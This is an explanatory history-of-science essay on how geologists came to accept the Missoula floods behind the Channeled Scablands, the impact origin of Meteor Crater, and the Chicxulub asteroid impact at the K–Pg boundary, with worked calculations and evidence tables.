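Joseph Pardee of the Geological Survey also spoke at the Washington meeting, on a minor point about the rubble below cliffs. In 1910 he had described the source of water that Bretz's flood needed. Faint shorelines run one above another around the valleys of western Montana. Thomas Chamberlin noticed them in the 1880s and compared them to gigantic musical staves. Pardee showed that they belonged to an Ice Age lake, Glacial Lake Missoula. A tongue of the ice sheet had blocked the Clark Fork River and held back about 2,000 cubic kilometres of water, up to 600 metres deep. Ice makes a poor dam because a deep enough lake can float it or tunnel underneath.

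Nobody knows why Pardee did not mention the lake that evening. His supervisor, Alden, had sent him to look at part of the scablands in 1922, and then told his own superior that conditions there "warn against premature publication". Bretz later suspected that Alden had talked Pardee out of a flood hypothesis. But Pardee had suggested Lake Missoula as a source in a 1925 letter to Bretz, so Bretz had the answer before the meeting. He did not use it because he thought that ice had covered the ground between the lake and the scablands, and that the lake was too small and younger than the flood.

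A simple division would have helped with the last of these doubts, that no source could have been large enough. At 160 cubic kilometres a day, a lake of 2,000 cubic kilometres would last about twelve and a half days. The volume comes from shorelines in Montana and the flow rate from high-water marks and slopes hundreds of kilometres downstream, yet together they describe a believable flood. A lake a hundredth of the size would have run out in three hours. This is a loose check, since two days or two months would also have been believable, but it answers the objection. Bretz admitted in 1969 that his own early figure of two weeks rested on the mistaken assumption that the whole lake could drain across the plateau. The scabland channels begin about 150 metres above the valley floor at the dam, so when ice also blocked the Columbia's own valley, the deepest water had no way out.

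By 1928 Bretz had accepted Lake Missoula as the source of his flood, and in December 1929 he told the Geological Society of America that an outburst flood, released when the lake's ice barrier broke, had eroded the scablands. Critics could still fairly ask for evidence that the lake had emptied suddenly, since it might have drained over years.

### Flint's leisurely streams

Richard Foster Flint of Yale, who became the leading textbook author on glacial geology, had already disproved one great-flood hypothesis. In 1882 James Dwight Dana, Yale's most famous geologist, had attributed the gravels and terraces of the Connecticut valley to an immense flood from the edge of the melting ice sheet. Flint made part of his early reputation by showing that the landforms came from stagnant ice melting in place. His own fieldwork, rather than Lyell's doctrine, therefore gave him good reason to distrust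 flood explanations.

Flint spent three summers in eastern Washington and a fourth, in 1936, on the easternmost scabland tract. In 1938 he published what is usually called the fill hypothesis, which needed no extraordinary amount of water. He proposed that meltwater streams no bigger than the modern Snake ran off the ice into existing valleys, while a landslide or a mass of ice blocked the Columbia far downstream and created a lake. As the lake rose, the streams slowed and dropped gravel until it buried the lower ridges. The streams then wandered across the top of this fill, undercutting the loess hills and crossing the buried ridges. When the lake drained, the streams cut down again, and any stream that lay above a buried ridge cut a notch through the rock. Flint interpreted the surviving patches of gravel, which looked like bars, as the remains of terraces.

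This was a serious proposal, and it explained the crossed ridges, which McKnight's did not. But Ira Allison of Oregon State College replied in 1941 that Flint's "leisurely" streams could not have dug deep basins in solid basalt, and that the lake sediments were younger than the gravels Flint had connected with them. A 1952 study of the Columbia Gorge found no sign of the dam.

Flint also argued that an ordinary river could carve scabland. The Snake River runs through similar terrain near Twin Falls, Idaho, and he knew of no unusual flood there. This was a reasonable use of actualism, but in 1968 Harold Malde showed that another Ice Age flood, from the predecessor of the Great Salt Lake, had carved the landforms Flint credited to the modern river.

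Other geologists proposed compromises or attributed the scablands to glaciers. Allison proposed in 1933 that jams of floating ice had raised the water a section at a time, which he hoped would make a flood "more generally acceptable". William Hobbs of Michigan thought that a lobe of the ice sheet had scraped out the scablands, and spent two field seasons trying to prove it. Both societies that had paid for his work refused to publish the results.

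### The ripples

In June 1940 geologists met in Seattle for a session on the Ice Age in the Pacific Northwest. Bretz had declined to come, saying that his evidence was in print. Pardee gave a talk called "Ripple marks (?) in glacial Lake Missoula". On the floor of Camas Prairie, a basin that the lake had once filled, he had found ridges of coarse gravel shaped like the ripples that a current makes in sand, but up to 15 metres high and as much as 150 metres apart.

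The ripples were strong evidence that the lake had emptied suddenly. Still water leaves mud, and a lake that drains over years has no current strong enough to pile gravel into ridges that size. In his full paper of 1942, Pardee estimated that water had flowed through one of the lake's main arms at a peak of about 42 cubic kilometres an hour. At that rate the whole lake would have emptied in two days.

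Pardee did not say where the water had gone, but members of the audience did. Flint had missed the talk, and when he led an excursion through the scablands afterwards, several of the party explained each of his stops by a flood from Lake Missoula. Pardee submitted the full paper a few months after he retired from the Survey, so it did not have to pass Alden's review.

Bretz went back in the summer of 1952, when he was nearly seventy. By then a government irrigation project had dug into many of the gravel hills and produced far better maps. He worked with George Neff of the Bureau of Reclamation and H. T. U. Smith, a geologist whose job was to doubt every interpretation. Aerial photographs showed giant ripples at a dozen places on the plateau. The ripples had been hard to recognise from the ground because they were covered in sagebrush. One set lay on top of a bar that Flint had described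 as a river terrace. The fill hypothesis could not explain these ripples, because a slow stream cutting into old gravel would not have left them metres high on top.

Baker, in *J Harlen Bretz (1882–1981)*, thinks the ripples did the most to convince sceptics. He adds that by the early 1970s a better understanding of fast, deep floods had shown that they could produce the effects Bretz described. In 1965 an international party of geologists crossed the region and sent Bretz a telegram that ended, "We are now all catastrophists." Some textbooks still called the question controversial in 1969. In 1979 the Geological Society of America gave Bretz its highest award, the Penrose Medal.

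### What Bretz got wrong

Bretz was right about the flood but wrong about several details. His first two proposed sources for the water were wrong, and he was late to accept the right one. He placed the flood in an earlier glaciation, but geologists now date the floods to about 18,000 to 15,000 years ago, near the end of the last glaciation. He also thought at first that there had been only one flood.

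The team of 1952 found signs of at least seven floods. Each time the dam failed, the ice advanced again and the lake refilled. Geologists have since found layers of flood sediment at many sites. *Rates of bedrock canyon incision by megafloods, Channeled Scabland, eastern Washington, USA* (Lehnigk, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) gives a combined count of 104 to 108 floods, which is probably an underestimate. According to O'Connor (2020), the last few floods came only a year or two apart, which suggests that the lake drained under its dam whenever it grew deep enough. It is not yet clear whether all the floods began this way or some were more violent.

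Estimates of the floods' size have moved in both directions. O'Connor (2021) reports that a flood needs a peak flow of about 20 million cubic metres a second near the lake's outlet, and 5 to 15 million at Wallula Gap, to reach the highest flood marks. These peaks are well above what Higgins calculated in 1925. At the Wallula rates, 2,000 cubic kilometres of water would pass in about one and a half to five days.

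Estimates of the flood flow through the great canyons have fallen. Earlier researchers calculated the flow needed to fill the present canyon to the high-water marks on its rim. But floods had cut the canyon, so some of the marks may date from a time when its floor was much higher and far less water was needed to reach them. Lehnigk and colleagues reconstructed the older land surface from side valleys that the floods had not touched. These valleys now end high on the canyon walls, and the team extended their slopes to the middle of the canyon to estimate where the old valley floor had been. They then simulated floods over that surface. In the upper Grand Coulee, 3.1 million cubic metres a second was enough to reach the marks, a fraction of what the older method gives.

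They calculated that floods of this size could have removed the canyon's 68 cubic kilometres of missing rock in about six episodes or fewer, with the waterfall at its head retreating several kilometres a day. This was gradual only in a relative sense, since each flood was far larger than any modern river, but carving the canyon did not require a single flood that filled it to the brim. Alden and Gilluly had been right to suspect that the scablands took more than one brief event to form.

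### How much each cause explains

The lack of a known source for the water explains most of the resistance up to about 1930. Gilluly's calculations were good, and a geologist who accepted the flood in 1927 would have had to accept a cause that could not have produced it. But the critics could have accepted the flood while rejecting the proposed cause, because gravel that runs uphill along the Snake can be explained only by deep water from the scablands, wherever that water began. The objection was much weaker after 1930, and little of it remained after Pardee's 1942 paper.

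Critics' unfamiliarity with the region explains less of their resistance than the popular story claims. It applies to Alden, and to Charles Keyes, who proposed a glacial origin for the Grand Coulee after looking at maps. But Flint and Hobbs had spent whole seasons there and still got it wrong. Field excursions changed minds in 1940 and 1965, but by then the visitors knew about the ripples at Camas Prairie. On the plateau, the most persuasive traces of the flood were too large to recognise easily from the ground, so geologists needed aerial photographs as well as fieldwork.

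Bretz blamed uniformitarian doctrine, and in accepting the Penrose Medal he hoped he had challenged "a too rigorous uniformitarianism". Baker agrees that Lyell's version of it limited what the critics would consider, and says that by the early twentieth century uniformitarianism dominated both working geologists' thinking and their textbooks. Dresow's reading of the period's leading theorists suggests otherwise, but it reveals little about field geologists, so doctrine may have influenced Bretz's critics more than it did the theorists. The objections themselves show a narrower habit of expecting rivers to cut valleys slowly, and geologists seem to have demanded less evidence for explanations that fit this expectation. Bretz had to identify a source for his water, while Meinzer could assume convenient crustal movements to put four outlets at the same level, and Flint could assume a dam on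 the Columbia that nobody had found. This habit probably explains a good part of the delay after 1930, though Flint also had a better reason for caution in his experience with Dana's flood.

The dispute lasted forty years partly because few people were working on the problem. Bretz turned to Greenland and then to limestone caves. Aaron Waters, who had argued for floods along the Columbia in 1933, moved on to volcanoes and then to war work. Between Pardee's paper and the fieldwork of 1952, little new evidence came from the plateau.

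A few critics were never fully persuaded. In 1953 Alden conceded that Lake Missoula might have caused violent floods, but he would not accept that a flood had made Pardee's ripples. Flint's 1971 textbook, the most widely used in the field, gave the scablands one sentence, which attributed them to the overflow of a lake at the edge of the ice.

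## How did geologists learn to recognise an impact crater?

Every geologist had seen a river rise, so Bretz's flood was a much larger version of something familiar, but nobody had seen a meteorite dig a large crater. In 1891 Grove Karl Gilbert, chief geologist of the United States Geological Survey, went to northern Arizona to find out whether a meteorite had made a crater there. He devised two sensible tests, carried them out carefully and wrongly concluded that it had not. Geologists argued about the crater's origin until 1960, when they found a mineral in it that no volcanic explosion could have made. That mineral and a few other marks of extreme pressure then helped them identify craters so old that any meteorites had rusted away.

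### Gilbert's two tests

Meteor Crater, then called Coon Butte, is a bowl about 1.2 kilometres wide and 180 metres deep in a flat limestone plain. Its raised rim is limestone and sandstone, with no volcanic rock. About ten tons of metallic iron lay around it in lumps. In 1886 a shepherd mistook one for silver. A prospector later offered a railway company "a vein of pure iron" two miles long, and the assayer who had examined his samples sent one to the mineralogist A. E. Foote. Foote visited the site and told a scientific meeting in 1891 that the iron had fallen from space. He did not explain the crater, but in the discussion afterwards Gilbert suggested that a meteorite much larger than the rest had made it.

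Gilbert described what followed in *The Origin of Hypotheses, Illustrated by the Discussion of a Topographic Problem* (1896). His colleague Willard Johnson visited the crater first and proposed that volcanic heat had turned underground water to steam, which blew out the rock. On this explanation, the meteorites had fallen on the same spot by coincidence. Gilbert put the odds against such a coincidence at at least 800 to 1. This is roughly a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. He warned that it did not make an impact 800 times as probable as steam, and he was right, because their relative probability also depends on how likely each event was to begin with. Still, he set out expecting to confirm the impact.

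Gilbert's first test compared the volume of the hole with the volume of the rim. If steam had made the hole, the rock in the rim should exactly fill it. If a large meteorite lay under the floor, it would take up some of the space, so the rim should contain more rock than would fit in the hole. Gilbert spent two weeks at the crater, mapped it with contours at three-metre intervals, and reconstructed the original plain. The hole and the rim each came to 82 million cubic yards, or about 63 million cubic metres.

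The second test was a magnetic search for the iron. Marcus Baker, an expert observer, took readings along two lines across the crater and found no variation larger than his measurement error. The two men then tried the instruments near iron cannon of known weight at the Washington Navy Yard, to learn how much iron the survey could have missed. A ball of iron 460 metres wide would have to lie at least 80 kilometres down to go undetected, and one 150 metres wide at least 16 kilometres down.

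Gilbert had fired balls of clay at a clay target and estimated from the results that the meteorite was about 460 metres wide, or possibly half that. Neither test found one, so he turned to steam as the explanation. There were hundreds of old volcanic vents within 80 kilometres, and in 1888 steam had blasted a crater nineteen times as large out of Mount Bandai in Japan, without any fresh lava. He also cited Lonar Lake in India, a round hollow with a raised rim, which an authority on Indian geology had said only a volcanic explosion could have made. Geologists now list Lonar as an impact crater, according to McCall's *Meteorite cratering*. Flint later made the same kind of mistake when he explained the scablands by comparing them with the Snake River, which geologists had also misunderstood.

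Both tests assumed that most of the meteorite had survived in one piece. Gilbert partly saw the problem. He wrote that the magnetic result ruled out an iron meteorite unless it was very deep or "quite small as compared to the diameter of the crater". He also published the objections of Edwin Howell, who had handled much of the iron. Howell thought the lumps might have been scattered through a mass of stone or iron sulphide, which would hardly move a compass needle. The impact might also have compressed the rock beneath the crater floor, which would have upset the comparison of volumes. Gilbert said that these points unsettled a conclusion that had begun to feel secure, but most geologists adopted it anyway.

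### Barringer's mine

Daniel Barringer, a Philadelphia lawyer and mining engineer, heard about the crater in 1902 and secured the mining rights before seeing it. In December 1905 he and his partner, Benjamin Tilghman, announced to the Academy of Natural Sciences of Philadelphia that a meteorite had made the crater. The Academy's notice, *Coon Mountain and its Crater* (1905), lists three findings. The meteoritic material fell at the moment the crater formed, some of it lay 150 metres below the crater floor, and sandstone apparently still in its original place lay less than 300 metres down. The last finding counted against the steam theory, because volcanic heat should have come up from below. Rosen (2015), in *Benchmarks*, adds that the two men found upside-down rock layers in the rim debris, and sandstone crushed to a powder too fine to feel gritty between the teeth.

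A still better clue was sandstone that had melted into glass and carried stains of nickel and iron. In *Further Notes on Meteor Crater, Arizona*, Barringer (1914) pointed out that no known eruption had melted quartz in this way. Lightning could melt it, but would not have supplied the nickel. He challenged the Geological Survey to give its reasons for preferring a volcanic origin, and complained that, as far as he knew, none of its members had examined the crater since his excavations.

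He ended the same paper with a much worse argument, borrowed from the Princeton physicist W. F. Magie. Barringer put the odds at one in many millions that meteorites would fall exactly where a steam explosion occurred, one in many more millions that they would fall at the same instant, and one in millions that steam would dig such a symmetrical hole. He multiplied these together and called the product the chance that steam had made the crater. The figures were guesses. Even good figures would have given the chance of finding such evidence if steam were the cause, which differs from the chance that steam was the cause, as Gilbert had understood.

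Barringer was also certain that 5 to 10 million tons of iron, or more, lay under the crater. He drilled first in the middle and later to the south. When a drill jammed 419 metres down, he decided that it had struck the meteorite, as Masaitis recounts in *The Meteor Crater, Arizona*. He and his backers spent more than $600,000, although Gilbert's magnetic survey had already given them good reason not to, despite being poor evidence against an impact. Ten million tons of iron would form a ball about 135 metres wide, and by Gilbert's figures the survey would have missed a ball that size only if it lay well over ten kilometres down.

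The geologist George Merrill had visited the crater at Barringer's invitation and accepted that an impact had formed it. By 1908 he had also suggested that much of the meteorite had evaporated. Barringer disputed this as firmly as he disputed the steam explosion.

### Why so little iron remains

In 1929 the astronomer Forest Moulton calculated the energy needed to throw out the rock, and from that the size of the meteorite. He concluded that it had weighed less than 500,000 tons and that the impact had destroyed most of it. Barringer received the final calculations in late November and died of a heart attack within days. The next year, according to The Helena Independent's *Swarm of Small Meteors as Cause of Vast Crater* (1930), Moulton told astronomers that a swarm of small meteors totalling 300,000 tons had made the crater.

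A moving body's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. An iron ball 50 metres wide has a mass of about 510 million kilograms. At 12.8 kilometres a second, its energy is

E = ½ × (5.1 × 10⁸ kg) × (12,800 m/s)² ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁶ joules

or about 10 megatons of TNT. Published estimates vary a good deal. Shoemaker (1959), in *Impact mechanics at Meteor Crater, Arizona*, calculated 1.4 to 1.7 megatons at about 15 kilometres a second. Jay Melosh's later model, which *Mystery of Arizona's Meteor Crater Solved* describes, has a body of 300,000 tons partly breaking up in the air, with about half of it reaching the ground intact at 12 kilometres a second.

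An iron meteorite travelling at 12.8 kilometres a second carries about twenty times as much energy as its own weight in TNT, and roughly ten times as much as it takes to vaporise the iron. The ground absorbs a large share, but enough remains to melt or vaporise most of the metal. The meteorite stops in a tiny fraction of a second, within a distance much smaller than the finished crater. A shock wave spreads from there in all directions, so the crater is nearly round even if the meteorite came in at a slant. Gifford worked this out in 1924 by comparison with dynamite and TNT, as McCall notes, and added that nobody should expect to find the projectile under the crater.

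Gilbert's clay balls had misled him because they moved far too slowly to explode. They made dents less than three times their own width, whereas Meteor Crater is about 24 times as wide as a 50-metre meteorite. The table below shows each estimate as a solid ball of iron and compares its volume with that of the hole.

| Estimate | Width | Mass | Share of the hole's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert, probable size | 460 m | about 400 million tons | about 75% |
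| Gilbert, smallest possible size | 230 m | about 50 million tons | about 10% |
| Barringer, 1914 | about 135 m | 10 million tons | 2% |
| Moulton, 1929 | under 50 m | under 500,000 tons | 0.1% |

If Moulton was right, Gilbert's comparison of volumes could not have detected the meteorite even if it had survived whole.

Barringer had tried to defend his belief in a huge mass of iron by supposing that it arrived slowly. But the Earth's gravity alone accelerates anything falling from deep space to about 11 kilometres a second, and air hardly slows a body weighing 10 million tons. At that speed it would have had the energy of nearly 150 megatons of TNT and dug a much larger crater.

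Much of the missing metal was in the soil. The meteorite collector H. H. Nininger set out to test Moulton's idea and found huge numbers of tiny metallic droplets, rich in nickel and cobalt, around the crater. Barringer and Tilghman had both seen the droplets but ignored them, according to Meteorite Times' *Impact Power and the Tiniest Proof*.

### Marks that volcanoes do not leave

Between the 1920s and the 1940s, geologists identified small craters with meteorites beside them in Estonia, Arabia, Australia and elsewhere. In 1947 a shower of iron meteorites made more than a hundred craters in eastern Siberia. Geologists could prove that a crater came from an impact only by finding pieces of the meteorite, as French (2004) explains in *The importance of being cratered*. Weathering destroys these fragments, so the test worked only for young craters, nearly all of them small. Many older circular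 structures had badly shattered rock but no meteorites, and geologists usually called them "cryptovolcanic", meaning formed by a hidden volcanic explosion.

In the late 1950s Eugene Shoemaker, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, compared Meteor Crater with craters from nuclear tests in Nevada. One of these, Teapot Ess, was made by a 1.2-kiloton bomb in 1955. It had the same upside-down layers in its rim, apron of debris and shattered bedrock as Meteor Crater. This was a new kind of actualism, because the modern process used for comparison was a recent human invention. The comparison showed that a sudden release of energy near the surface could produce these features without leaving a large object in the hole, but it could not show where the energy at Meteor Crater had come from.

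Shoemaker sent samples of the sandstone to Edward Chao, a mineralogist at the Survey. In July 1960 Chao, Shoemaker and Beth Madsen reported that it contained coesite, a dense form of quartz that Loring Coes had made in a laboratory in 1953 and nobody had found in nature. Coesite takes more than 15,000 atmospheres of pressure to form. The rock above the sandstone had exerted only about 25 atmospheres, so trapped steam would have burst out long before it approached the required pressure. A large impact can easily produce that pressure. Coesite also forms naturally at great depth in the Earth, so it proves an impact only in rocks that have never been buried that deeply. In 1962 researchers reported stishovite, which needs still higher pressure, from the same crater.

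Shocked quartz proved even more useful. Under a microscope, quartz grains that have been through an impact show several sets of thin, closely spaced parallel bands along particular planes in the crystal. McIntyre described these bands in 1962 in rock from the Clearwater Lakes in Canada, and later work found that in nature only impacts produce them. Quartz is also common and lasts for billions of years. Geologists later found shocked grains at the K–Pg boundary. Other supposed markers, such as those offered for an impact in the Younger Dryas cold period, remain in dispute.

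Shatter cones are cone-shaped fractures in rock, large enough to see without a microscope. Robert Dietz had argued since 1947 that only impacts make them, and most geologists agreed after they kept finding the cones alongside shocked quartz. French wrote in 2004 that nobody understood how the cones form any better than in 1960. Geologists accepted the evidence without knowing the mechanism, whereas Lyell had counted the lack of a mechanism against the evidence that the Baltic coast was rising.

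The number of known impact structures on Earth rose from about 15 in 1960 to 50 in 1968 and nearly 100 in 1980. Recent counts differ slightly but are close to 200. Kenkmann (2021), in *The terrestrial impact crater record*, lists 198 confirmed structures and 10 more whose shock evidence is not yet good enough. *Impact Earth*, a 2022 review, lists 188 with evidence of shock and 13 without, and *Archives of impact* (2026) gives a total of 195. Mars has hundreds of thousands. Earth has far fewer because wind, rain, ice and the movement of tectonic plates have removed most of them (Science News, *Erosion has erased most of Earth's impact craters. Here are the survivors*).

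### Doctrine or a missing marker?

Shoemaker suggested in 1984 that geologists had been too steeped in Lyell's uniformitarianism to accept an impact. *The Coon Butte Crater controversy* reports this view but doubts that any single explanation is enough. Shoemaker's explanation does not fit Gilbert, who thought of the impact hypothesis himself and argued in 1893 that impacts had made the Moon's craters. The steam explosion he settled on at Coon Butte was also a catastrophe, but it had the advantage, to an actualist, that people had seen such explosions.

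The resistance after 1914 is harder to excuse. By then nickel-stained glass was strong evidence of an impact at this crater, and several geologists who visited, including Merrill, were convinced. The others probably deferred to Gilbert, whom they admired, and found it easy to ignore Barringer, a mine owner from outside their profession. Barringer made this easier by tying his case for an impact to his claim that the iron was buried there, so every failed drill hole seemed to count against both.

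For craters elsewhere, the missing marker explains much more. The number of recognised craters more than tripled within eight years of the discovery of coesite, partly because geologists found shock damage in "cryptovolcanic" structures they had known for decades. They had not generally become more catastrophist in the meantime. French points out that, if anything, the new theory of plate tectonics had drawn attention back to gradual change.

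Some specialists still rejected the impact explanation. Walter Bucher, the leading defender of an internal origin for these structures, published his case in 1963. He later visited Meteor Crater with Shoemaker, bringing a list of objections. One was that some of the debris might have come from a much deeper layer of rock, but within minutes he recognised its fossils as those of the limestone near the surface. *Walter Bucher's Last Field Trip and Conversion to the Impact Origin* records that he changed his mind about the crater. Geologists could accept that an impact had formed Meteor Crater without believing that impacts had affected life on Earth, and before 1980 very few scientists included them among the many proposed causes of the dinosaurs' extinction.

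## How was the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous established?

In the 1970s the American geologist Walter Alvarez was studying pink limestone in a gorge near Gubbio, in central Italy. The limestone formed on a deep sea floor, largely from the remains of plankton. A bed of clay about a centimetre thick interrupts the limestone at the K–Pg boundary. Below the clay, the limestone contains the shells of foraminifera, floating single-celled organisms, some up to two millimetres across. Just above the clay these species are gone, and the most common new species is too small to see with a hand lens. Alvarez wanted to know how long the clay had taken to settle, since this would show how quickly the plankton had died. His father Luis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, suggested measuring the iridium in the clay.

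### Why they measured iridium

Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust, probably because most of it sank into the core. Meteorites contain far more, and their dust drifts down all the time. If the dust falls at a steady rate, clay that settled slowly should contain more iridium than clay that settled quickly. Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, chemists at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, bombarded samples with neutrons, which made some of the iridium radioactive, and counted the gamma rays it gave off. This method can detect less than one part per billion.

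Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) reported in *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* that the boundary clay contained 9.1 parts per billion of iridium, about thirty times the roughly 0.3 in the clay from the limestone below. None of the 27 other elements measured in the first samples departed nearly as far from the general pattern. Two clay seams a little lower in the rock had no detectable iridium, so being clay does not explain the boundary layer's iridium. Iridium also rose by a factor of about 160 at Stevns Klint, a sea cliff south of Copenhagen, and about 20 at Woodside Creek in New Zealand. The Dutch geologist Jan Smit and his colleague Jan Hertogen had published a similar result from Spain in May 1980.

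There was far too much iridium to use it to measure how long the clay had taken to settle. Ordinary meteorite dust could account for the rise at Gubbio only if all the other sediment had settled at about a thirtieth of its usual rate. Currents of exactly the right speed might have swept the clay away and left the dust, but they would have had to do so in both Italy and Denmark at the time of the extinctions, and at no other time the team had sampled. Seawater was another possible source, but the team measured water off California and calculated that a column 100 metres deep held at most about a twentieth of the iridium in a centimetre of the Danish clay. Crustal rock has very little iridium, so enough rock to supply the excess would have raised the other elements well above their measured levels.

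### Ruling out a supernova

Other scientists had already attributed the extinctions to a supernova, an exploding star, which would also have scattered iridium. From the amount of iridium at Gubbio, Alvarez and colleagues calculated that the star would have had to explode about a tenth of a light-year from the Sun. They put the chance of this happening in the last 100 million years at about one in a billion, but they took the idea seriously because they could test it.

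A supernova should produce about one atom of plutonium-244 for every thousand atoms of iridium. Plutonium-244 has a half-life of about 80 million years, so the Earth's original supply is gone, but more than half of any that arrived 65 million years ago should remain. The team found none in the clay, though they could have detected a tenth of the expected amount. They conceded that seawater might have separated the plutonium from the iridium.

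Their second test avoided this problem. Iridium has two stable isotopes, atoms with different masses, and their ratio is about the same throughout the solar system. In iridium from a single supernova, the ratio might differ by as much as a factor of two. The ratio in the boundary clay matched that of ordinary iridium to within 1.5 per cent. Reactions in seawater could hardly have changed the ratio, because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. But iridium from deep inside the Earth would also have matched, so the test did not rule out volcanoes as the source.

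### From iridium to an asteroid

Once they had settled on an asteroid, the team could estimate its mass from the iridium it had left:

M = sA/f

Here s is the mass of iridium under each square centimetre of ground at Gubbio, A is the surface area of the Earth, and f is the fraction of iridium in a type of primitive meteorite whose composition scientists consider typical of the solar system. With their figures,

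M = (8 × 10⁻⁹ g/cm² × 5.1 × 10¹⁸ cm²) / (0.5 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶ g

or about 80 billion tonnes. The published value is slightly lower, 7.4 × 10¹⁶ grams, presumably because the inputs above are rounded. This would be the whole mass only if all the debris had spread around the world. When the volcano Krakatoa erupted in 1883, it threw out about 18 cubic kilometres of material, of which about 4 reached the stratosphere and circled the globe. The team therefore divided by 4/18, or 0.22, and got 3.4 × 10¹⁷ grams. They admitted that an impact might behave very differently from a volcano, but they had no other figure to use.

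The width of a ball of mass M and density ρ is

d = (6M/πρ)^(1/3)

which gives 6.6 kilometres for a density of 2.2 grams per cubic centimetre. The Danish clay had about ten times as much iridium, which gives 14 kilometres.

They also estimated the asteroid's size in other ways. Counts of asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit suggested that one at least 10 kilometres wide hits about every 100 million years, which roughly matched the five great extinctions in the previous 570 million years. If the boundary clay was fallen dust, its thickness implied an asteroid 7.5 kilometres wide. The team settled on 10 kilometres, give or take 4.

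The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because calculating a diameter involves taking a cube root, which shrinks errors. An asteroid 14 kilometres wide has almost ten times the mass of one 6.6 kilometres wide. The second estimate also assumes that impacts caused the great extinctions, which is part of what the team hoped to show. Still, the iridium and the thickness of the clay are separate measurements, and they could have produced sizes that were implausible for an asteroid.

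### The proposed killing mechanism

An asteroid of this size would strike with the energy of about 100 million megatons of TNT, ten million times the estimate for the impact that made Meteor Crater in Arizona. It would throw up about sixty times its own mass in pulverised rock. Alvarez and colleagues proposed that dust in the stratosphere had blocked sunlight for several years, the same length of time that dust from the Krakatoa eruption had coloured sunsets.

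They assumed that Krakatoa's dust had blocked about 3 per cent of the light. By that measure, 33 times as much dust lets through a fraction 1/e, or 37 per cent, and each further 33 Krakatoas cuts the remainder by the same proportion. The impact would have put up about a thousand times as much dust as Krakatoa:

e^(−1000/33) ≈ e^(−30) ≈ 10⁻¹³

Real dust scatters some light instead of absorbing it all, so they thought a ten-millionth of normal sunlight might have reached the ground. This is a tenth of the light of a full moon, far too little for photosynthesis.

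Floating algae would have died first, followed by the animals that fed on them. Land plants could grow back from seeds and roots, but large plant-eaters and their predators would have starved in the meantime. No land vertebrate heavier than about 25 kilograms is known to have survived. Small mammals may have lived on insects and rotting plants.

This was much the weakest part of the paper, since it scaled up a single eruption a thousandfold. The team also reported conflicting evidence from the San Juan Basin of New Mexico, where the highest dinosaur fossils seemed to lie in rocks younger than the level at which the plankton died out at Gubbio. That would mean the dinosaurs had outlived the impact. The team predicted that this apparent difference in timing would turn out to be a mistake.

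### What else an impact should have left

Several other traces should exist if a large asteroid hit the Earth, and geologists spent the following decades looking for them.

| Expected trace | Result |
|---|---|
| Iridium at the same level around the world | Found in Europe and New Zealand by 1980, and at many other sites since |
| Boundary clay unlike the clay around it | Clear differences in Denmark, smaller ones in Italy |
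| Shocked quartz | Found in Montana in 1984, then across the world |
| Droplets of melted rock | Spherules, or tiny beads, at many sites, and unaltered glass in Haiti |
| A crater about 200 km wide, unless the sea floor had hidden or destroyed it | Chicxulub, 180 to 200 km wide and of the right age |
| Dinosaurs and plankton dying out together | Dinosaur fossils close below the boundary in Montana |
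| Possibly, impact debris at other mass extinctions | No convincing case |

Supporters of a volcanic cause, led in the 1980s by Charles Officer and Charles Drake, replied that some volcanoes also give off iridium. This was a reasonable answer to the iridium evidence in the first row of the table, but it didn't explain the shocked quartz, because no eruption is known to leave several sets of shock bands in a quartz grain.

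The arrangement of the debris is even harder to explain without an impact. In their 2010 review, *The Chicxulub Asteroid Impact and Mass Extinction at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary*, Schulte, Alegret and 39 colleagues compared more than 350 boundary sites. Within 500 kilometres of Chicxulub, on the coast of Mexico's Yucatán peninsula, the deposits are from one metre to more than 80 metres thick. Between 1,000 and 5,000 kilometres away, they consist of a layer of spherules 2 to 10 centimetres thick under a thinner layer that contains the iridium and most of the shocked quartz. Beyond 5,000 kilometres, they are usually a single layer of red clay 2 to 5 millimetres thick. The spherules and quartz grains also get smaller and scarcer with distance.

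The two layers at middle distances from the crater formed because the debris travelled in two ways. Melted rock from near the surface flew out of the crater and landed first. Vaporised asteroid and shocked rock rose in a hot plume, spread around the planet and settled later. Zircon grains in the debris crystallised about 545 million years ago, the same age as the deep rock at Chicxulub. Together, these traces are strong evidence of a single impact there.

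### The missing crater

In 1980 the team had not found a crater. Geologists knew of only three craters at least 100 kilometres wide, but two were far too old and the third was probably too young. The team estimated a two-thirds chance that the asteroid had landed in the ocean, where surveys were poor and plate movements had destroyed much of the floor since the impact.

The missing crater was therefore weak evidence against an impact. Suppose that geologists could not have found a crater in the ocean and had an even chance of finding one on land. They would then have failed to find a crater five times out of six if the impact was real, and every time if it was not. The likelihood ratio against the impact was therefore only 1.2.

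Pemex, the Mexican state oil company, already had evidence of the crater. In 1978 Glen Penfield, a geophysicist working on a magnetic survey for the company, noticed an arc in the readings off the north coast of Yucatán. An older gravity map showed a matching arc on land. The two arcs formed a circle about 180 kilometres across, centred near the village of Chicxulub. Pemex had drilled there decades earlier, struck crystalline rock and taken it for the remains of a volcano.

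In October 1981, Penfield and Antonio Camargo, a Pemex geophysicist, presented the circle as a possible impact crater at a meeting of exploration geophysicists in Los Angeles. Many of the scientists who most wanted to find the crater were at another conference that month, in Snowbird, Utah. Carlos Byars, a reporter for the *Houston Chronicle*, wrote about the Yucatán circle and its possible connection with the dinosaurs' extinction, but impact researchers took no notice. Penfield looked for the old drill cores but could not obtain them.

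By 1990 Alan Hildebrand, a graduate student at the University of Arizona, was following the debris towards its source. Coarse beds in Texas looked as if a giant wave had laid them down, and a boundary layer in Haiti was about half a metre thick and rich in altered spherules, so the impact had to be fairly near. Byars met Hildebrand at a conference that year and told him about Penfield. Hildebrand and Penfield tracked down surviving samples from the Pemex wells and found shocked quartz in them. They described the crater in a 1991 paper, with Camargo among their co-authors. The next year, argon dating showed that the melted rock in the crater and the glass in Haiti were the same age, to within the error of the method.

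Hardly anyone had rejected Penfield and Camargo's idea, because most of the people who could have judged it had not heard it. They also could not have proved an impact in 1981, since they had no rock samples and a circle on a map of gravity and magnetism can have other causes. As with Bretz's flood, someone working on a different problem already had the missing information.

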